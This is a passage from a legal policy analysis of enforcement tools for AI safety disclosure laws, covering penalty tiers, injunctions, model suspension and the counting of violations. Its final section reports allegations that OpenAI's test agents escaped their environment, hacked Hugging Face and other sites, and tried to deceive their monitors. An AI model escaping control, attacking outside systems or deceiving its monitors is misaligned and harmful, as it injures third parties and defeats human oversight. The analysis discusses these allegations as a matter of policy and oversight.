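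The same amendments added the good-faith exception. Under the July text, a false statement made honestly and reasonably would have been a violation in one of the lower penalty tiers. Under the final act, it is not a violation. California therefore moved the state-of-mind test from setting the fine to defining the breach, but only for false statements. The final text was stricter on late documents, since developers lost both the lowest tier and the right to correct the violation first.

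The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators also removed the July version's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An auditor's report would have been very useful to an attorney general trying to prove a knowing violation.

### The case for tiers

A judge can already impose less than SB 53's maximum on a developer that made an honest mistake, but a deliberate lie about testing a model for biological weapons risks has the same $1 million cap as a carelessly late report. Separate tiers for knowing and negligent breaches let the legislature raise the fine for lies without raising it for mistakes, so a developer that is already late still has a reason not to lie about why.

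Different penalties also reduce the risk that large fines will make frameworks vaguer. For the developer with 40 specific commitments, a $537 million fine made accidental breaches cost about $107 million a year on average. Capping the fine for an accidental breach at $250,000 lowers that to $50,000 or less. The developer can then keep specific commitments in its framework, while still facing a very large fine for lying about them.

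Fairness supports the same design. A company that tests carefully and makes an unlucky mistake has done nothing that deserves a fine. Calling it a violator alongside a company that lied also makes the label less meaningful, which matters if concern for reputation helps deter violations.

### The case against tiers

Proving that a company knew about a breach is expensive. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under SB 53, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. If a company with $70 billion in revenue disputed what dozens of its engineers knew, the case could take up much of that team's time.

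A breach that is harder to prove also takes a larger fine to deter. If having to prove knowledge cuts the state's chance of winning in court from 85% to 40%, the overall chance that the company pays falls from about 25% to 12%. The fine needed to deter the false safety statement in the earlier example then rises from $537 million to about $1.1 billion.

This objection is much stronger against a rule that punishes only knowing breaches than against tiered penalties. If the state fails to prove knowledge, it can still collect the lower fine under a tiered statute, but it collects nothing under section 4(e).

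The more serious objection is that tiered penalties can reward a developer for not checking its claims. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that another test would contradict a safety claim it is about to publish. If the test did, an honest developer would have to delay the model, which would cost $134 million, as in the earlier example. Skipping the test therefore saves about $27 million on average. If the claim later proves false, the developer can truthfully say that it did not know.

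A fine for unknowing false statements deters developers from not checking only if it exceeds $537 million, assuming a 25% chance that they pay it. Deterring lying takes the same fine, because the one-in-five chance that an unchecked statement is false reduces the expected gain and the expected fine equally. A low penalty tier for all unknowing false statements would make not checking the cheapest option.

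### Dealing with wilful ignorance

Courts already treat some ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who orders staff not to open a worrying log would meet this test, but a company that never built a monitoring system probably wouldn't.

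A higher penalty tier that includes recklessness would cover more breaches than one limited to actual knowledge. The federal False Claims Act, which penalises people who submit false claims for government money, defines "knowing" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An AI statute could copy that definition. A developer that saw a one-in-five chance that a claim was false and published it without checking would then face the higher fine, if the government could show that the developer had recognised the risk.

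A duty to inquire avoids most of the argument about what the developer believed. The statute could require a developer to make specified checks before publishing a safety claim, and fine it for skipping them whether or not the claim is false. The fine can be smaller because a developer that skips the checks can owe it every time, not only in the one case in five where the claim is false. In the example, the fine has to exceed about $107 million if the developer has a 25% chance of paying it, or $54 million if auditors raise that chance to 50%. However, a fixed list of checks can become a formality as models change, so a regulator would have to keep updating it.

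The law could also make a named officer certify each report. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies certify their financial reports, and a knowingly false certification is a crime. The FRONTIER Act requires signatures from the lead compliance auditor and from the lead partner of an outside verifier, but not from an officer of the developer. A useful certificate for a transparency report would state that the officer had:

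- read the report
- asked the heads of testing, security and monitoring whether they knew of contrary evidence
- disclosed any serious contrary result that remained unresolved

Certification gathers scattered knowledge in one person and creates a record for a court. It can also become a chain of signatures in which everyone relies on the person below. A company might choose a junior officer to take the blame, so the statute should specify which position must certify. SB 53's fines apply only to companies, so a legislature that also wants to fine the officer would have to add that penalty.

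### A three-tier schedule

This schedule combines these remedies with the caps discussed earlier. It treats recklessness and wilful blindness as knowledge, and keeps the exception for statements that are honest and reasonable.

| Tier | Breach | Cap | Developer with $70 billion in revenue | Developer with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A late or incomplete document, or a departure from the framework, without knowledge | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
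| 2 | A negligent false statement or unreported incident; a skipped inquiry; a document knowingly withheld | The greater of $1 million or 0.2% of group revenue | $140 million | $1 million |
| 3 | A knowing false statement, concealed incident or departure from the framework | The greater of 3% of group revenue or five times the gain | At least $2.1 billion | At least $15 million |

Suppose a developer with $70 billion in revenue reports in March that its model gave no useful help with biological weapons, then releases the model. In June, outside researchers show that the model does help. The original test had cut long answers short, so the dangerous instructions never appeared in the results. The table shows how the outcome depends on what happened inside the company.

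| What happened in March | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | Three-tier schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company made every required check, and none could have revealed the fault | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| A routine check would have revealed it, but nobody ran the check | Up to $1 million | No breach | Tier 2 |
| An engineer mentioned the cut-off answers in a chat channel, and the report's author never asked the testing team | Up to $1 million | Uncertain; a court might add their knowledge together | Tier 2 |
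| The author saw the engineer's warning and published without checking | Up to $1 million | Probably no breach, unless a court finds wilful blindness | Tier 3 |
| The author knew that the result was wrong | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million a day | Tier 3 |

The schedule penalizes a careless company more than a careful one and a lying company most, which SB 53's single cap does not guarantee. But for this company, the maximum fines in tiers 2 and 3 differ by almost $2 billion, so both sides would fight over whether the author saw one chat message. Staff might also stop putting warnings in writing. Because the tiers set only maximum fines, a judge can reduce the first problem by imposing similar fines for the most serious tier 2 breaches and the least serious tier 3 breaches.

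The first row leaves another gap, because the company's statement was innocent in March and neither SB 53 nor section 4(e) expressly requires it to correct the report in June. Repeating the claim would be a new false statement, but leaving the old report online might not be. The schedule therefore needs to require companies to correct a safety claim within a fixed period, such as 15 days after learning of the error. Knowingly missing that deadline would belong in tier 3.

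### First Amendment limits

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak and to punish it for what it says. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can fairly easily require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products or services. Courts apply much stricter review to requirements to publish opinions on disputed subjects.

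California has lost cases over the second kind. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled against parts of a law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court upheld an injunction against a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful content. In November 2025, the court blocked a California law on climate-risk reports while an appeal was pending, but left in place a separate law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions.

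A developer would cite *NetChoice* to argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is also an opinion about a controversial danger. The state's best reply is that SB 53 asks a company to describe its own tests and procedures for its own product, not to judge other people's speech. The legislature also strengthened the state's case between July and September by dropping the July text's requirement that developers publish the reasoning behind each decision to release a model. The final act requires only summaries of the assessments, their results and related steps. Incident reports are even easier to defend because they concern specific events and go to the government confidentially.

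Penalizing false statements raises a separate constitutional problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that false speech can be constitutionally protected. Governments can still punish fraud and misleading commercial speech. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), a fraud case against fundraisers, the Court stressed that the state had to prove the fundraisers knew their claims were false and meant to mislead donors.

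The state-of-mind standard therefore matters most for statements that are not clearly commercial. A transparency report accompanies a product and describes how the company tested it, so a court would probably let California punish a negligent falsehood in the report. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated even a company's public defence of its factory conditions as commercial speech. A chief executive's essay on whether AI threatens humanity is much closer to political debate, but SB 53 could cover a careless factual error in it.

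Section 4(e) largely avoids this danger because it covers only transparency reports and requires proof of knowledge, but it lets careless claims about safety tests go unpunished. A better division would apply the negligence standard to required documents and to specific factual claims about a developer's own tests, safeguards and compliance. For everything else a developer says about catastrophic risk, the state would have to prove knowledge or recklessness.

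## When to order compliance instead of, or before, a fine

A developer can pay a $1 million fine for a missing transparency report and still not publish it. Under SB 53 the duty to publish continues, but California would have to go back to court and argue that the same omission is a new violation. A compliance order can instead require the developer to publish a missing document, correct a false one, hire an outside auditor, or keep a model off the market until it has made the disclosure.

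An order is most useful when the public still needs the information. If a developer is still hiding an incident, for example, the facts may help other companies prevent a similar one, so getting them matters more than collecting a fine. When a report has already gone online three weeks late, there is nothing left to order, and only a fine can deter the next delay.

A compliance order can only require what the law already requires. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. He sees no realistic way to use the act to make xAI match its competitors. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" would give a judge more to enforce, if a judge there could issue an order.

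### What California and New York left out

The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed compliance orders by letting the attorney general seek a fine and "injunctive or declaratory relief" in the same case, according to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack Legal Research. That version also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an injunction could have stopped a release. The amended section 1427 provides only for a fine, as does SB 53's penalty clause.

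New York also lost declaratory relief, in which a court rules on what the law requires but imposes no punishment. It would suit disputes like the one over OpenAI's framework, where the company and its critics disagreed about what an ambiguous promise meant. A judge could settle the promise's meaning, so that the next departure from it would clearly be a breach.

The California and New York attorneys general may be able to get injunctions under older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and a breach of SB 53 is arguably unlawful. New York's Executive Law allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business, so it might not cover a single missing report. Authorizing injunctions in the AI statute itself would be more reliable than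 depending on either law.

### Notice and time to correct

The mildest measure is a letter from the enforcer that identifies the breach and gives the company time, often 30 days, to correct it before any fine. The enforcer doesn't need a judge, so it can send the letter on the day someone notices the breach. This works well for honest mistakes that are easy to fix, such as omitting one required subject from a framework.

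If a developer can avoid a fine entirely by correcting a breach within a cure period, it can wait for the regulator's notice before complying. It then keeps whatever it gained in the meantime, however high the maximum fine is. A cure period also does little about a false statement, because customers may already have relied on the statement when choosing the model.

In the EU, a lenient start lasted more than a year. The AI Act's duties for model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on August 29, 2026, the Commission sent binding information requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about complying. Some of these companies may have had a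 later deadline for older models, so the number of actual breaches is unclear.

A drafter can limit the damage from a cure period by offering it once, for a few days, and only for late or incomplete documents. If the company misses the deadline, the fine should accrue from the original breach, not from the end of the cure period.

### Injunctions

An injunction requires a lawsuit. The government has to prove the breach, or show early in the case that it will probably be able to prove it, and a judge then writes the order. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but a preliminary injunction usually takes weeks or months, and a final injunction may take years. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court.

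Section 4(j) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow "an injunction ensuring compliance" with any of the section's duties. Because a developer must publish its transparency report before or at deployment, a judge could probably order it either to publish the report or to stop offering the model until it does. Most judges would order publication, since that is less disruptive.

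The bill makes these injunctions unnecessarily hard to get quickly. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a government agency seeking a preliminary injunction must normally pass the same test as a private party, including proof of likely irreparable harm, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Section 8 of the bill, on emergency orders, does provide otherwise by requiring a judge to enforce an order "without the showing of irreparable harm". Section 4(j) has no such language, so a developer could argue that a missing report causes no irreparable harm. A drafter who wants fast orders should copy the language from section 8.

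Injunctions also can't fix a problem that Bullock found in the June draft, which did not clearly require a developer to act on its auditor's findings. The July bill has the same problem. A very large developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Nothing in section 5 requires the developer to make the corrections, so a judge could order it to send the description but not to repair the safeguard.

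Orders to correct false statements can take the longest. In 2006 a federal judge ordered American tobacco companies to publish statements correcting what they had told the public about smoking. The companies fought over the wording, and the first statements didn't appear until November 2017. An order to an AI developer would be easier to defend if it required the developer only to publish a specific test result, not to admit wrongdoing.

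### Consent decrees with monitoring

In a consent decree, the company and the government agree on terms and a judge turns them into an order. The company usually doesn't have to admit breaking the law, and the government can get terms it might not win at trial, such as a named executive responsible for disclosures, an outside monitor with access to internal records, and regular reports to the court for several years. In California and New York, where the law doesn't require audits, a decree may be the only way to get one.

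A decree suits a developer that has repeatedly departed from its framework, because the company has to change how it works and somebody has to check that the change lasts. It is a poor remedy for a single missing report, which the developer could publish long before negotiations ended. A decree can also become outdated. The FTC took almost eight years to get from its first complaint against Facebook to a fine for violating the resulting order, and terms written for one generation of AI models may be meaningless for the next.

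The company may also bargain for weak or secret terms. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate on future models. The two sides negotiated privately, with no judge to approve or supervise the terms, so other developers could not tell what the government would expect of them. Requiring a judge to approve the decree in open court reduces that risk.

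The EU has an equivalent that does not require a judge. Under the AI Act, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

### Periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment charges a company for each day it disobeys an existing order. It starts only when the company misses a deadline in the order, and it ends when the company obeys. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine instead punishes past days of breach. The bill counts those days from the start of the breach, whether or not anyone has complained.

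The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the best-known version. Under its Article 76, the Commission can charge a very large platform or search engine up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it:

- fails to give correct and complete information after a formal decision requiring it
- refuses an inspection
- disobeys interim measures, binding commitments or a decision that it has broken the act

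Once the company complies, the Commission can set the final sum below the accrued amount. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, 5% of daily turnover is about $9.6 million. The DSA does not regulate AI models as such, but it can cover a model built into a platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

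The payments accrue quickly, but the order they enforce may take a long time to issue. The Commission opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023 and decided it two years later. It then gave the company 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. A disclosure statute could avoid most of this delay because it already sets the date a report is due.

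American judges can do something similar by fining a company for each day it remains in contempt. But in *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court required a criminal jury trial for $52 million in contempt fines over widespread breaches of a complicated injunction. Enforcing an order to publish one named document by Friday is much less likely to require such a trial than enforcing an order to follow a 60-page safety framework.

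Article 101 of the AI Act does not provide for daily payments. A provider that ignores an information request risks a one-off fine, although the Commission considers the length of the breach when setting the amount.

### Suspending a model

The most severe order stops the developer from releasing or using a model. A legislature can base this order on either danger or a missing disclosure, and most current proposals base it on danger.

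#### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is "present or impending". Failing to file a report would not meet that test, even though the report might have contained evidence of such a risk.

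The process has these steps:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
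4. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one while the first is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding.

If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. Until that order is issued, the developer can bring only constitutional claims against the provisional order in court. If the model brought in 5% of the revenue of a company that makes $70 billion a year, the company could lose about $432 million over 45 days before a judge reviewed the government's reasons.

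As reported, the text sets a penalty of up to $10 million per violation for anyone bound by an emergency order who violates it, and each day counts as a separate violation. A person who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. The prison term matters because $10 million a day might not be enough to deter a company. A model that brought in 20% of a company's $70 billion annual revenue would earn about $38 million a day.

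Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It should not prevent an injunction under section 4(j) against releasing a model without its report, because that injunction would be based on the missing report. A developer would probably argue otherwise, so the bill should settle the point expressly.

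#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let only a federal judge in Washington, D.C. suspend a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers but covers more causes, including help with chemical and nuclear weapons.

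The main difference is that a judge would test the government's evidence before a suspension under Anthropic's draft, but weeks after one under the FRONTIER Act. A judge can act within days in an urgent case, but the department would first have to prepare a case that persuades someone outside the government. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the question, since the government shut off its models four months before the draft became public. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

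#### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model itself. European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern
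- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

A provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101. The first power does not cover Article 55, which sets out the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. To obtain a missing safety document, the Commission would more naturally use a binding information request, which would give officials the document without making it public.

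A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it could probably investigate only a few models at once. A recall would also carry political risk. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a competition law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

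#### Holding a release until the disclosure arrives

Two American bills would make disclosure a condition of release. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about their systems before deploying them, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The Act would also impose steep daily fines on violators, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

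The FRONTIER Act's condition for release is narrower. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement, which only identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. The bill's clearest hold on release therefore depends on one of its least important documents. The daily penalty is $10,000, which a company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in about every four and a half seconds.

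A hold for a missing transparency report should be simpler than an emergency order, because a judge would only have to check whether the report exists and covers the required subjects, not decide how dangerous the model is. The hold could end automatically when the developer publishes the report.

### The powers side by side

| Measure and status | What the decision-maker can order | Who decides | If the developer disobeys |
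|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | No order in the penalty clause | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| RAISE Act, original text, since replaced | Injunction or declaration | Court | Contempt of court, for an injunction |
| RAISE Act, section 1427, from January 1, 2027 | No order in the section | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(j), bill | Compliance with any duty in section 4 | Court | Contempt of court |
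| FRONTIER Act, section 8, bill | Suspension or restriction of a model | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations |
| Anthropic's draft, not public law or an introduced bill | Suspension of a model | Federal judge in Washington, D.C. | Contempt of court |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
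| EU Digital Services Act, in force | An end to the breach | European Commission | Up to 5% of average daily turnover per day |

### A report withheld for 30 days

Suppose a developer with $70 billion in revenue has a new model ready, but the evaluation it must summarise in its transparency report will take another 30 days. The model will bring in 5% of the company's revenue, or about $9.6 million a day. If the developer launches now and publishes the report 30 days later, it earns about $288 million more than if it waits. The table assumes the state always acts and any order takes effect after ten days.

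| Response | Developer pays | Developer keeps | Days on the market without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day cure period | Nothing | $288 million | 30 |
| Single $1 million fine | $1 million | $287 million | 30 |
| $1 million for each day from launch | $30 million | $258 million | 30 |
| Order after ten days, then 5% of turnover a day | $192 million | $96 million | 30, or 10 if it withdraws the model |
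| Release hold after ten days | Nothing | $96 million | 10 |

The single fine equals about two and a half hours of the new model's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily charge adds up to 30 times that amount, but the developer still keeps nine-tenths of its gain. A charge that ran from the first day would have to exceed $9.6 million a day to make the launch unprofitable, or about $38 million a day if the developer had only a 25% chance of paying it.

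The 5% payment and the hold leave the developer with the same amount because the model happens to bring in 5% of revenue. If the model brought in 10%, the developer would earn about $19 million a day from it and pay $9.6 million, so it would keep selling the model. The hold would still work because its effect does not depend on an estimate of the gain.

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same model would earn only about $68,000 a day. A charge of $1 million a day would be about 15 times that gain, so a hold would be unnecessary.

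A mistaken hold is also far more expensive than a mistaken $1 million fine. If the judge misread a complete report, the large developer would lose $9.6 million a day, and businesses that had built products on the model would lose access to it. A hold before launch avoids cutting off those businesses. After launch, a judge could stop new sign-ups and let existing customers continue.

### Objections to relying on orders

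How quickly an order takes effect depends mostly on who must approve it first. The tobacco companies delayed their court-ordered corrections for 11 years, whereas the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for 19 days. A statutory deadline, such as a hearing within five days, could make a disclosure order fast while still requiring a judge's approval.

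Companies will fight orders in court, especially if a release is at stake, just as they would fight a large fine. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe Anthropic's challenges to the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. An appeals court let one designation stand, but a different court found constitutional and procedural faults in another and permanently blocked it. Those cases depended on contested judgements about national security. It is much easier to prove whether a report is on a website, so a developer would have less to litigate.

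A stronger objection is that a disclosure hold gives officials dangerous power over releases. The government never publicly disclosed a specific threat from Fable 5, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders disputed the case for restricting it. An official who disliked a company could abuse a hold in the same way, by repeatedly calling its report inadequate. The safest design allows a hold only when a report is missing or omits a required subject, and leaves disputes about accuracy to an ordinary penalty case.

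An order that only requires future compliance leaves the first breach unpunished. In the example, the developer keeps the $96 million it earned in the ten days before the hold. A statute can fix this by allowing both an order and a fine in one case, as New York's original text did and section 4(j) would, and by letting the fine cover what the developer earned before the order took effect.

Orders share one limit with fines: no judge can order a developer to report an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

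## Counting violations, with four cases worked in dollars

Under a per-violation cap, a company can owe at most the cap multiplied by the number of violations. Legislators argue about the cap but often leave a court to determine the number of violations, which can vary far more than the cap.

Suppose a developer puts the same false claim about a biological weapons test in two documents. Together the documents contain five false sentences and cover three models. They stay online for 90 days, and 200,000 people read them. The table gives the maximum fine under SB 53's $1 million cap and under the $2,500 cap in California's Unfair Competition Law.

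| Unit | Violations | At $1 million each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 2 | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Model | 3 | $3 million | $7,500 |
| False sentence | 5 | $5 million | $12,500 |
| Day online | 90 | $90 million | $225,000 |
| Person misled | 200,000 | $200 billion | $500 million |

If a court counts each reader as a separate violation, the $2,500 cap allows a total penalty more than five times as large as the $1 million cap allows when a court counts each day as a violation.

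Counting documents makes violations easiest to prove, but a 300-page report full of false statements counts the same as a false one-page document. Counting sentences lets a prosecutor multiply the fine by charging each false sentence separately, and lets a company shrink it by writing longer sentences. Counting models suits a missing safeguard, because each release creates a separate danger. Counting days gives the company a reason to correct the breach quickly.

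Counting one violation per person works well for a sales pitch that costs each customer money, but badly for catastrophic risk, because most of the people in danger never read the developer's documents. It also needs a low cap, since no court would impose a $200 billion penalty.

### Limits on a related series

Federal vehicle-safety law sets a low cap per violation, $27,874 under the Transportation Department's inflation adjustment of December 2024, but counts each defective vehicle as a separate violation. Without an overall limit, a defect in a million cars would expose the manufacturer to about $27.9 billion. The statute therefore limits the total for a "related series of violations" to about $139.4 million, which the manufacturer reaches at the 5,000th car.

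The same two figures apply when a manufacturer fails to give the government required safety information, except that violations are counted by the day. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury and certain warranty claims. The limit for one series was then $35 million, and Honda paid it twice because the regulator treated the two kinds of claim as separate series. A series limit can therefore lead to disputes over which violations are related.

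The vehicle statute also has a weakness that an AI law should not copy. Its provision on knowingly giving false information that the company has certified as accurate sets a lower maximum penalty than its provision on failing to provide information. Before inflation adjustments, the maximum for certified false information is $5,000 a day and $1 million for a series of violations, compared with $21,000 a day and $105 million for failing to provide information.

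The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, has no series limit. If Congress added a $20 million limit covering all types of breach, the maximum penalty for a framework published 60 days late would fall from $60 million to $20 million, which seems sensible. But the maximum for a lie left online for 90 days could also fall, from $90 million to $20 million, so the limit should exclude knowing breaches.

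### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 does not say that each day is a separate violation. The breaches listed in its penalty clause suggest three natural units: the document, the statement and the incident. Suppose that in one year a developer fails to produce its framework, four quarterly summaries of internal risk and the transparency reports for five models. It would face a maximum of $10 million for ten violations. Under New York's RAISE Act, the same ten could cost $28 million if every breach after the first counts as a subsequent one.

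The state could argue that a developer fails to publish on every day that the document is missing. The developer has better arguments on the other side:

- California law elsewhere makes daily penalties explicit. Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer, allows up to $2,500 "per day for each violation".
- SB 53 already tells the court to consider severity, and a long delay is more severe than a short one. The length of the breach can raise the fine within the cap without adding violations.

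A court would probably count a late document as one violation. New York's act supports reading its main penalty the same way, because it sets a daily charge for a missing disclosure statement but not for a missing framework.

Departures from a framework have no natural unit for counting. If a framework promises three safeguards and the developer releases two models without any of them, a court could find one violation (the framework), two (the models), three (the safeguards) or six (each safeguard on each model). The maximum penalty under SB 53 would range from $1 million to $6 million.

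### California's suit against OpenAI

No court has yet counted violations of SB 53, and California's largest case against a frontier developer may not change that. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

The case arises from the July attack in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs of the escape for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state calls those assurances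 misleading and says OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

The state describes the attack as part of a pattern. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents when the state sued. The complaint names incidents involving the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one of them, on September 20, OpenAI allegedly detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in.

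The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. That may affect how serious a judge thinks the conduct was, but it doesn't refute the charge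 that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged public nuisance, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

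#### Why the state may have avoided SB 53

Press accounts describe one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither those accounts nor the complaint's caption mentions a claim under SB 53. The complaint could still rely on a breach of SB 53 indirectly, as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state could also ask to add a direct claim later.

One likely reason for leaving it out is that OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. Because the attack injured nobody, the state would have to show that the models' alleged attempts to deceive their monitors demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

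The other two relevant breaches fit the allegations better, though not perfectly. OpenAI's assurances about its test environments might count as false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the state would have to connect them to a danger large enough to meet SB 53's definition of that term. SB 53 also penalises a developer for departing from its published framework, but the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke might not be part of that framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can instead show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public.

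The older laws also provide remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. Two or three violations of SB 53 would bring at most $3 million in total penalties.

The reporting gap may close. OpenAI itself wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations were due on November 16, the day of the lawsuit.

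Such a change would make the count matter much more. If an amended SB 53 treated each of the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI had not made public as an unreported incident, the maximum penalty would be at least $53 million. A developer would argue that incidents with the same cause, such as one badly isolated test environment, are a single violation.

### How California courts count under the Unfair Competition Law

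The Unfair Competition Law caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation and requires the court to impose something for each one. The judge considers the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, how long they lasted, whether they were wilful, and the defendant's wealth. The statute doesn't define a violation, so courts have developed rules case by case, partly under a companion law on false advertising with the same cap:

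- In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted customers. A salesman who told one customer several lies committed one violation.
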